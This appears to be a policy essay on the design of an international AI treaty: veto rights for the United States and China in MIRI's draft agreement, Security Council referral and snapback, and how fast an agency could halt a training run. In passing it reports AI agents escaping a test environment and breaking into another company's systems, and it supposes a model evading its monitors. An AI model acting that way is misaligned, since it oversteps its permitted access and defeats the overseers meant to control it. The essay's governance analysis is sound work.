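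The Soviet position later softened. In December 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that no state could use the veto to obstruct the daily work of inspectors, but he kept the veto for Security Council decisions on punishment. Baruch would not compromise, and the commission approved his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

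Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original American proposals, thought Baruch's clause would achieve nothing except a Soviet refusal. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide for themselves whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. The clause may not have changed the outcome, because Stalin was already building a bomb and was reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. But Molotov's distinction between inspection and punishment is still useful for an AI treaty.

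### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI. Their November 2025 draft agreement would give the United States and China the veto that Baruch refused to allow.

Article III creates an Executive Council that starts with only two members, the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the director-general and approves short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. All its "proactive" decisions require consensus, so a proposal fails if either country objects. A separate Coalition Technical Body does the daily work and proposes changes to the technical rules, but each Council member can veto its decisions. The Council may invite other states to join its debates and may show them sensitive information, but they do not vote.

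Article IV extends this control to individual training runs. The draft bans runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either inspector can refuse, whether the run is in California, Shanghai or Bangalore.

MIRI's earlier draft, with its 15-member council, gave neither country a veto.

| Decision | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
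|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | 8 of 15 votes | both countries |
| Appoint or recall the director-general | 10 of 15 votes | both countries |
| Exempt an activity from the training limits | 10 of 15 votes | the director-general, unless either country vetoes it |

Scher and colleagues argue that voting power should reflect the fact that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. They also want the agreement to adapt quickly, and changes need fewer governments' consent if only two have votes. They leave other Council seats to negotiation, since other powerful states will also join only if the terms suit them. The earlier council could have inspected an American data centre over American objections. The later draft removes that power to make American and Chinese membership more likely.

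The proposal describes the Council as modelled on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no member of that Board has a veto. The American–Soviet missile treaties, which the proposal also cites, are a much closer precedent. Each side checked the other, and neither could be outvoted because nobody else had a vote.

Expanding the Council would make proposals harder to pass, because every new member would get a veto. If each member independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a proposal, a council of two would pass 81% of proposals, a council of five 59%, and a council of ten 35%. Vetoes could also disrupt appointments. If China lost confidence in the director-general, it would need American agreement to recall them, and when the four-year term ended, either country could block a successor and leave the post empty.

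### American and Chinese positions in 2026

American officials have rejected international control of AI altogether, so a veto might not be enough to persuade the United States to join. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg promoted partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

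The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI did not justify a pause or a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

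China is more open to international rules. At the same meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, a greater say for developing countries and a global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. These positions fall far short of agreeing to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. Fu also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, presumably meaning American alliances. A council of two would be even more exclusive, and China would have to explain to developing countries why it had joined one.

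The two governments have been willing to deal with each other directly. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These talks have the same two members as MIRI's council, but nothing in these reports suggests that the talks could limit anyone's training runs.

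Other governments want to go further without waiting for the United States and China. By Stanciuc's count, 21 countries had signed the September call for an international institution a day after its publication. They include the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and the United Arab Emirates, which has data centres. An agency of such states could agree on tests, share accident reports and perhaps use chip-making machines as leverage, but it could not order a halt in the United States or China.

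### What would each veto protect?

A government might need a veto over some decisions and not others. A veto over new rules prevents the agency from imposing obligations the government never accepted. The United States might agree to a limit of 10^26 operations but reasonably refuse to let other states cut it to 10^24 the following year. This is the strongest case for a veto, because American companies could lose much of their business even though no one had broken the treaty.

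A veto over inspections on a country's own territory is much harder to defend. The United States and China would each join largely to learn whether the other was keeping to the limits, and neither would learn much if both could keep inspectors out. Article III by itself has this problem, because challenge inspections need the Council's approval and the suspected country would have half the votes. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep watching each other with satellites and other intelligence, so a refusal would at least alert the other side.

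The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that great powers can accept less protection than a veto. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accused state nor its accuser takes part in that decision. The United States, Russia and China all joined on these terms. But Congress then passed a law that lets the American president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The great powers may have accepted the rule partly because they didn't expect anyone to use it against them.

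A veto over findings of breach makes the accused a judge in its own case, as Baruch objected. Supporters can answer, as Acheson did, that a vote cannot restrain a superpower anyway. But a finding could still give the Netherlands grounds to stop servicing chip-making machines, or persuade a doubtful ally to support sanctions.

Removing the accused state's vote wouldn't work in a council of two. If China could not vote on its own case, the United States, which would probably be the accuser, would decide alone. The agency would need other states on the council, or a panel of independent experts, to make a finding that anyone else would believe.

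### How two vetoes could freeze a limit

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for those who must agree before a change can happen. He argues that change becomes harder as their preferences move further apart. Two vetoes may therefore do little harm when the United States and China roughly agree on a limit, but a lot of harm when they don't.

Suppose again that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, and that each country wants the limit to keep pace. At the start China wants a limit of 10^24 operations, the United States wants 10^26, and the treaty adopts the Chinese figure. A year later China wants to halve the limit, but the United States still thinks it is much too low. The two cannot agree on a cut until the American preference falls below 10^24, which takes more than six and a half years. By then, developers within the limit can train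 systems that would have needed 100 times as much compute at the start. If the two countries' preferences had differed by a factor of four, the limit would have stayed fixed for only two years.

The vetoes also prevent either country from loosening the limit alone, which appeals to people who want a long halt. MIRI's draft starts with a very low limit, so a deadlock would at first favour caution. Better algorithms would gradually weaken that protection, which is one reason the draft also restricts AI research.

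The approval of individual runs could also deadlock. If American inspectors rejected Chinese runs to slow a competitor, China could reject American ones in return. A hospital system in India that needed a run of 10^23 operations might then wait for approval because of a dispute that did not involve India, unless the director-general had exempted medical uses and neither power had objected.

### Narrower vetoes

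Drafters could protect the two countries without giving them a veto over every decision. The table shows what an outvoted AI power could still do under each option.

| Option | New training limit | Inspection at home | Finding of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over amendments only | block it if it requires an amendment | cannot block | cannot block |
| Veto, but no vote in its own case | block | cannot block | cannot block |
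| Veto that needs a second state | block with a partner | block with a partner | block with a partner |
| Veto that expires | block until the expiry date | block until the expiry date | block until the expiry date |
| Right to withdraw, no veto | leave | leave | leave |

An AI treaty could give the United States and China a veto over amendments only. The NPT gives its five recognised nuclear-weapon states this kind of veto, since an amendment needs the approval of all of them as well as a majority of the parties. How much the veto protected the two countries would depend on where drafters put the training limit. Changing a limit in the main text would take an amendment, which either country could block, but a limit in a technical annex could change without their consent, and they would probably object to that.

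Barring a member from voting in its own case may not be enough if another member can block the decision. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of its values, but only after all the other members agree that a breach exists. When Poland and Hungary both faced proceedings, each promised to protect the other. The United States and China seem less likely to protect each other, although two governments that were both cheating might prefer not to accuse each other.

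Suppose a council has 15 members, and a veto by the United States or China counts only if at least one of the other 13 members supports it. If each of the 13 had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the country casting the veto would find a partner 75% of the time. Requiring three partners would reduce its chance of finding enough support to 13%. Requiring one partner is therefore a weak condition, but it would force a government to persuade at least one other that its objection was reasonable.

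An AI treaty could let each use of the veto expire. An objection might delay a new limit for 90 days, after which 12 of 15 members could adopt it. Ending the veto itself on schedule can be hard. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community was due to extend majority voting to more subjects in January 1966. France boycotted Council meetings for about seven months beforehand, and returned after a compromise that in practice let governments insist on unanimity over very important interests. The UN Charter made a weaker promise to small states, allowing for a conference to review the Charter but requiring all five permanent members to ratify any amendment. No such conference has met.

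A state can escape any of the agency's decisions by withdrawing, but this is such a drastic step that a government would be unlikely to threaten it over something as minor as a reporting form. It would use a veto much more readily. Withdrawal also ends the agency's oversight of the departing state's data centres. A six-month notice period, like the one in the 1987 American–Soviet missile treaty, would at least let inspectors stay while other governments decided how to respond.

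Giving a country a veto over new limits but no vote in its own case seems the easiest of these options to defend. It would protect each country from obligations it had not accepted and still let the agency check its compliance with those it had. This is close to Molotov's position on inspection, though he also wanted to keep the veto over punishment. The arrangement would not satisfy a government that rejects any international authority over AI, as the United States did in September.

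### The objection from everyone else

States without a veto have reason to fear that safety rules would preserve the advantage of the leading AI powers. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported pacing frontier AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, French President Emmanuel Macron said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and compute to build their own open models.

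MIRI's draft would give countries like France grounds for complaint. A French company would have to submit its code and training data to the technical body before any training run above 10^22 operations, and that body would share information about the run with the United States and China. France would have no vote on any of this, and if it stayed out, the members would deny it AI chips.

Defenders can reply that most countries have no say over American and Chinese laboratories now, and would gain a great deal if an agreement stopped those laboratories from building something catastrophic. The training limits would also apply to the United States and China. The NPT, by contrast, let five states keep nuclear weapons that it denied to everyone else, and nearly every country still joined. Countries in MIRI's coalition that don't have a Council seat would pay nothing towards the regular budget.

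This is a good argument for accepting American and Chinese vetoes over a halt, but not for giving the two countries control over a medium-sized training run in Brazil. A treaty could let a majority of a wider council approve such runs, with inspectors from several countries, and neither AI power would lose any protection for its own companies.

A 2024 advocacy essay, *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, proposes starting without the United States and China, which could join later. An open assembly would write the treaty without vetoes, with votes weighted at first by population and GDP. A shared AI laboratory worth more than $15 billion would attract members. The proposal is modelled on the American constitution of 1787, which took effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it, although the previous rules required unanimity for any change.

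One weakness of that precedent is that Virginia and New York, two of the most important states, ratified within weeks of the ninth state, and the union would have been very fragile without them. An AI assembly could build its laboratory without the United States and China, but it could not stop a training run in either country until they joined, and they might then ask for vetoes as a condition of joining.

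## What would a link to the UN Security Council add?

An AI treaty would bind only the states that joined it, but the UN Security Council can give orders to all 193 UN members. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can require them to freeze a government's assets or stop selling it particular goods, and no other body can impose such sanctions on every state. For example, it could forbid every country from selling AI chips to a government that hosted a banned training run. Article 103 puts these duties above a state's other treaties, so a government could not cite a trade agreement as a reason to keep selling.

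### Nine votes and no veto

A Council decision needs nine votes out of 15 and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. By long practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block the decision.

Questions of procedure also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. At a 2026 meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, Russia and China voted against an agenda to discuss Iran's nuclear programme and lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Either country can therefore stop the Council from acting on a subject, but their two votes cannot stop it from meeting.

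On the same assumptions as for the council of 15 described earlier, only 2.6% of voting patterns in the Security Council would pass a decision, compared with 18% when only the United States and China have vetoes. In practice the Council passes a far larger share of proposals, but its five vetoes make decisions hard to pass when the permanent members disagree.

### How the IAEA refers a case

Because the IAEA has little power to punish anyone, its Statute connects it to the Council. Article XII.C sets out the route:

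1. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board decides whether a breach occurred and calls on the state to correct it at once.
3. The Board reports the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
4. If the state doesn't correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's help and ask for materials and equipment back. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights.

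The Statute sets no deadline for the report to the Council. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not report it until September 2026, because the report required another resolution (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Council doesn't have to act on a report.

Article III of the IAEA Statute also requires the IAEA to notify the Security Council when its work raises a question within the Council's competence, even if no one has broken a rule. An AI agency might need a similar provision for cases where an AI system has escaped its developers' control but no government has broken the treaty.

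### What referral achieved

VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, counts six cases of non-compliance with nuclear safeguards (VCDNP 2022). Three of them are little help in judging what referral to the Security Council adds. Romania and Libya had admitted their violations, so the IAEA's Board reported them to the Council only for information, and Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait. The other three cases had very different outcomes.

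| State | Board reports it | Council's first demand | First Council sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993, and again in February 2003 | 11 May 1993, by 13–0 with 2 abstentions | 14 October 2006, by 15–0 |
| Iran | 4 February 2006 | 31 July 2006, by 14–1 | 23 December 2006, by 15–0 |
| Syria | 9 June 2011 | none | none |

Russia and China had supported Iran's referral, and the Council imposed sanctions within 11 months. It added three more rounds, the last in June 2010 by 12 votes to 2 with 1 abstention. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 by 2013. It accepted limits in 2015, but by then the United States and the EU had imposed much harsher sanctions on its oil and banks. The Council's sanctions probably made it easier to persuade other countries to join the American and European ones, though nobody can fully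 separate the effects of the two.

Syria had secretly built a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Council members discussed the case privately in July 2011 and took no action. No one put a resolution to a vote, so no veto was needed. The case was also less urgent than Iran's because the reactor no longer existed.

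When North Korea was first referred to the Council, the Council asked it to cooperate. After the second referral, the Council did nothing for more than three years. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, but then did so within five days. It tightened them repeatedly until December 2017, always unanimously, but North Korea kept its weapons. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed further sanctions that the other 13 members supported.

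On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date, but the panel needed a new mandate every year, so a single veto could end it. The United States and its allies have since set up their own monitoring team.

### The snapback

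When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, Western governments wanted sanctions to return quickly if it cheated. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, so the negotiators arranged for the Security Council to vote on whether to keep the old ones lifted rather than whether to reimpose them.

Resolution 2231, which James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, ended seven earlier resolutions on Iran once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. Any state in the deal could later notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and if it didn't, they returned automatically. Diplomats call this procedure the "snapback". A veto could no longer protect Iran, because Iran now needed a resolution to pass, which took nine votes and no veto. A permanent member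 that reported a breach could veto that resolution even if the other 14 members supported it.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected that it had no right to use the procedure because it no longer took part in the deal. The Council's president took no action, and most governments ignored the American announcement that sanctions had returned. Even an automatic penalty evidently depends on governments agreeing about who may trigger it.

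France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still in the Iran nuclear deal when they tried to restore UN sanctions in 2025. They had to act before 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Security Council Report (2025), from an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the early steps of their attempt.

| Date in 2025 | Step | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | The three governments notify the Council | – |
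| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted | – |
| 19 September | The Council votes on the draft | 4–9–2 |
| 26 September | The Council votes on a Russian and Chinese draft to extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4–9–2 |
| 27 September | The sanctions return | – |

Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan cast the four votes in favour both times. Each draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto.

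Russia and China have never accepted the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Russia also holds that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the subject, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France replies that the snapback legally restored the older resolutions.

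The dispute has weakened enforcement. The returning sanctions included a panel of experts to monitor them, and the UN Secretary-General proposed its members, but they were never approved. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, with 11 votes in favour and 2 abstentions. The sanctions remain in effect. The snapback stopped Russia and China from blocking the sanctions, but they could still block later steps that needed the Council's agreement, much as the United States could stop the WTO's appeals by blocking appointments.

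The Council met again on Iran in October 2026 after the IAEA's new referral. Russia called the meeting illegal, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Murphy had thought concrete action unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes.

### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has held several meetings on AI but has adopted no resolution on it. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held an open debate in September 2025.

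The closest the Council has come to a decision is a statement on science, technology and innovation that its president issued in October 2024. Such statements need the consent of all 15 members, and this one imposed no limits on AI. A statement specifically about AI followed on 31 December 2025, but only four members issued it: Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

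On 23 September 2026 France convened the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the subject belongs to the Council because AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

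Several speakers at the meeting proposed international measures. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building systems to verify commitments.

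The permanent members disagreed much more. France wanted a global mechanism within the UN. The United States rejected global governance, and Russia said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua. The United States or Russia would probably have vetoed a resolution to create an AI agency, or even to back one.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* reaches a similar conclusion about a smaller step, a dedicated Council body on AI. The permanent members lack the agreement needed to create one, so the paper recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert panels. An informal expert group on technology did meet for the first time on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Six days later, António Guterres asked the Council's members to work towards common baselines for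 frontier AI and shared methods of verifying its risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

I doubt the law is the main obstacle. Before imposing sanctions, the Council must find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39 of the Charter. *Aware but Unwired* notes that the Council hasn't worked out how this applies to AI, but it has interpreted "threat" broadly before. In 2014 it unanimously called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to peace. In 2004 it unanimously ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could order states to enforce a limit on AI training in the same way, if no permanent member vetoed the order.

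### Whom could the Council punish?

The United States and China could each veto any sanctions against themselves. The other three vetoes belong to Russia, the United Kingdom and France. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have no veto, although a friendly permanent member might veto sanctions against them. For example, the United States would have a strong reason to veto sanctions on the Emirates over a data centre owned by an American company.

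The Council would be useful mainly against states other than the United States and China, and only when those two agreed, but this could still matter a great deal. If both accepted a training limit and a developer moved its chips to a country outside the treaty, both would want to stop it, and a Council resolution could bind that country without its consent. The unanimous votes on North Korea up to 2017 show that rival permanent members can cooperate in this way for years. Smaller states could reasonably object that the link would enforce limits on them but never on the two countries that do most AI development.

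An AI agency would also have an alternative to the Council that the IAEA lacks, because the few governments that control chip production could cut off supplies on their own. A Council order would mostly help against smuggling, since it would also bind the countries that smugglers ship through.

### Four possible links

Drafters could choose among at least four arrangements.

| Link | After the agency finds a breach | Who could prevent Council sanctions |
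|---|---|---|
| None | Members use the treaty's own penalties | Any permanent member, if a state took the case to the Council |
| Reporting only | The agency may send its findings to the Council | Any permanent member |
| Automatic referral | The findings go to the Council without another agency vote | Any permanent member |
| Pre-agreed penalties | Sanctions start after 30 days unless the Council votes to stop them | Nine Council members, if no permanent member objects |

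Even without the link, any UN member could bring a dispute or a threat to peace to the Council, so leaving it out would matter less than it may seem. But the Council would then hear mostly from the accusing country. A report from international inspectors would carry more weight than American or Chinese claims about each other's data centres.

Automatic referral to the Council would have saved almost 15 months in Iran's latest case, though it wouldn't have changed any votes there. It would also remove a chance to bargain, because a state may correct a breach to avoid being reported. If the agency used automatic referral, it should probably do so only for serious breaches, such as a hidden training run, and not for a mistake in counting chips.

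Pre-agreed penalties are the only option in the table that avoids a veto by the accused, but the United States and China would have to accept them first. To bind every UN member, the penalties would need to be adopted in a Council resolution, which either country could veto. The permanent members agreed to a snapback of sanctions against Iran in 2015, but an AI version could also be used against the permanent members themselves.

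Copying the trigger in Resolution 2231 would make this worse. The United States could accuse China on its own judgement and then veto any resolution to stop the penalties, and China could do the same to the United States. Drafters could prevent this by starting the 30-day countdown only after, say, ten of the 15 members of the agency's own council found a violation. I still expect both governments would refuse sanctions they couldn't block.

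They might accept milder penalties within the treaty, such as losing a vote or access to shared computing power until the breach ends. The agency could apply these automatically unless its own council voted to stop them. The penalties would not reach states outside the treaty, so the agency could still report those cases to the Security Council, which could act only if none of its five permanent members vetoed the action.

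## How could an agency halt dangerous AI work within hours or days?

Sanctions come after a breach, and a training run could end before any council had agreed on them. Scher and colleagues rate an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. A cluster of 20,000 H100s working at 40% of that speed would reach 10^24 operations, the training limit in both of MIRI's drafts, in about 35 hours. An agency that needed a week to call a meeting could only investigate such a run after it had ended.

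An agency can act faster if treaty drafters decide in advance what happens when members don't agree. Under some voting rules, nothing happens until enough members approve. Under others, one state or the agency's staff can start an inspection or a halt, which goes ahead unless enough members object. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran worked this way.

A halt could require a council vote to start, or it could take effect unless the council votes to stop it. If all 15 members vote and a simple majority decides, both rules give the same result, because eight votes in favour leave only seven against. The results differ when members abstain, stay away or can't get instructions from their capitals in time. Requiring a supermajority makes the difference larger. If the threshold is ten votes, six members can prevent a halt under the first rule or keep one going under the second.

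### Two treaties with opposite inspection rules

Governments have agreed to both kinds of rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Staff prepare the inspection in the meantime. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

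The nuclear test ban treaty has the opposite rule. At least 30 of the 51 members of its council must approve an inspection within 96 hours, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The last row of the table is based on the assumption that every member votes and is equally likely to vote for or against.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
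|---|---|---|
| Votes required | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to start one |
| Smallest group that can block an inspection | 31 | 22 |
| Smallest group that can make sure it happens | 11, by not objecting | 30 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Chance that it goes ahead | 99.9% | 13% |

The accuser and the accused may not vote. If both sit on the council, nine of the other members can keep a chemical inspection going, while 20 can block a nuclear one. An abstention helps a chemical inspection go ahead but helps block a nuclear one. If each council split evenly between votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, the chemical inspection would go ahead and the nuclear one would not.

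Diplomats negotiating the test ban called these the "red light" and "green light" approaches. China wanted inspections to be hard to start, and late in the talks the other negotiators conceded a threshold of 30 votes instead of a simple majority of 26. Negotiators setting up an AI agency would have to settle much the same argument with China.

Under the test ban treaty, an inspection team must arrive within six days of the request and send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling, however, requires 26 votes in favour. Drafters of an AI treaty could also divide a halt into steps, some of which would continue unless members voted to stop them, while others would need a vote in favour.

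Even the chemical rule could be too slow for AI. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. In those five days, the cluster of 20,000 chips could perform 3.4 × 10^24 operations.

The host may also cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Doing this in a data centre could hide most of the evidence. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site but not people on foot, who could carry a trained model out on a drive. MIRI's drafts let inspectors search people as well as vehicles.

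No state has ever used either procedure, and the test ban treaty isn't in force. The texts therefore show what governments were willing to sign, but not whether a council could meet a 12-hour deadline or whether a great power would let inspectors in. Fear of an inspection may still have deterred some states from cheating.

Keeping an inspection procedure ready costs money even if it is never used. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) asked its staff in 2003 and again in 2008 to stay ready for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025). Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million ($91 million), largely because the United States had not paid. A state that disliked fast inspections could therefore slow them down by withholding its dues,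 without casting a vote.

### Oil emergencies

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. If its staff find that members have together lost 7% of their oil supply, or soon will, members must cut consumption and share oil. Under the original rules, stopping these measures took 60% of the weighted votes and the support of three quarters of the members.

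Even so, the system isn't very fast. A committee of members checks the figures, then the Governing Board reviews the finding. These two steps can take eight days, and members have another 15 days to put the measures into effect.

Members never used this procedure between 1974 and 2022. The Iranian revolution of 1979 more than doubled the price of oil, but the group's shortage stayed below 7%. A fixed trigger for AI could miss a danger in the same way, for example if a better algorithm made a risky system possible with far fewer operations than the limit.

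Members instead used a more flexible method, releasing oil from their emergency stocks together by agreement five times from 1991 to 2022. In January 1991 they approved a plan six days before the bombing of Iraq began and activated it within a day of the first strikes. With good preparation, a vote to start acting can evidently be fast enough, at least when members want the same thing and nobody is accusing anybody, but a halt order would rarely meet those conditions.

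### Health emergencies

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency after hearing from a committee of experts, without a vote by member states.

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its experts met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but were divided over whether to declare an emergency, so the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited. He declared one on 30 January, after a second meeting. In the week between the meetings, confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818.

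The WHO's rules didn't force its director-general to wait before declaring an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020. In 2022 he declared one over mpox, although nine of his advisers were against it and six were in favour. But in January 2020 he needed China's cooperation to get information, which may have made him more cautious. The head of an AI agency would depend on the United States and China in a similar way, and would still face that pressure even if no vote were needed to halt work.

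A health declaration also requires much less of governments than a halt order would. The accompanying recommendations are not binding and lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. Many countries restricted travel in early 2020 even though WHO advised against it.

### The emergency clauses in the AI drafts

Both of MIRI's drafts let the director-general change certain rules without a vote if waiting would create a security risk. These rules are the training limit, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change takes effect immediately and lasts 30 days.

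*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* then gives the 15-member council 24 hours to seek consensus on the change, after which a majority of those present and voting can keep it. The November 2025 draft instead requires both the United States and China to approve the change, so either can end it by withholding consent.

Neither draft says whether the director-general could reissue the same change on day 31. If reissuing were allowed, the 30-day limit would have little effect, so a final treaty should prohibit this.

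The agency can also pause a training run it is monitoring, or a whole class of runs, if a model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. A pause needs no vote and has no expiry date. But the veto that the November draft gives each power seems to cover pauses.

For routine approvals, the two drafts differ on whether a developer can start a run without a reply from the agency. Under the earlier draft, a developer who reports a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations can start it if the agency hasn't replied after 30 days, though the agency can extend that period repeatedly. Under the November draft, the developer can't start until both powers' inspectors approve the run.

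### A suspected run in the United States

Suppose an American company secretly starts a run on 20,000 H100s at an undeclared data centre, and an employee reports it to the agency six hours later. Neither draft sets a deadline for convening the council, so the meeting at hour 12 in the table is an assumption.

| Time | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The run begins | The run begins |
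| Hour 6 | The agency receives the tip | The technical body receives the tip and must share it with the United States and China |
| Hour 12 | Eight of 15 members can order an inspection | The United States can refuse an inspection |
| Hour 35 | The run passes 10^24 operations | The run passes 10^24 operations |
| Hour 36 | The United States must admit inspectors | The United States must admit inspectors, if it agreed at hour 12 |
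| After the inspection | Eight members can find a breach and order the United States to give up chips | The United States and China must agree on any finding |

The inspectors arrive an hour too late to keep the run under the limit, even though the council met unusually quickly. Asking the American government for an explanation first would take even longer, because both drafts allow five days for a reply.

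Which draft works better depends on whether the American government knew about the run. Both drafts require a government to stop any run it discovers above the limits. If the company had deceived its own government, the November draft might be faster, because officials in Washington would hear of the run at hour 6 and could close the site that afternoon. If the government was responsible for the run, it would learn from the same tip that someone had reported it. The draft includes a promise to protect the informant's identity, but that could be difficult if the body must hand over everything it receives.

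The staff's power to pause a run would help little here, because it covers runs the agency is already monitoring. Suppose instead that the company had declared the run and the model had begun to evade its monitors. Under the earlier draft, the agency could order a pause within minutes and keep it in place without a vote. Under the November draft, the United States could apparently veto the pause.

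### False alarms and missed dangers

Rules that make a halt easy to start also produce more needless halts. Suppose each of 15 council members judges the evidence correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, and votes accordingly.

| Rule | Chance of halting a dangerous run | Chance of halting a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Ten votes to start a halt | 40% | 3% |
| Simple majority | 79% | 21% |
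| Ten votes to stop a halt | 97% | 60% |

Members would also vote with their allies, so the real figures could be quite different. But the trade-off would remain, and only better evidence would reduce both kinds of error at once.

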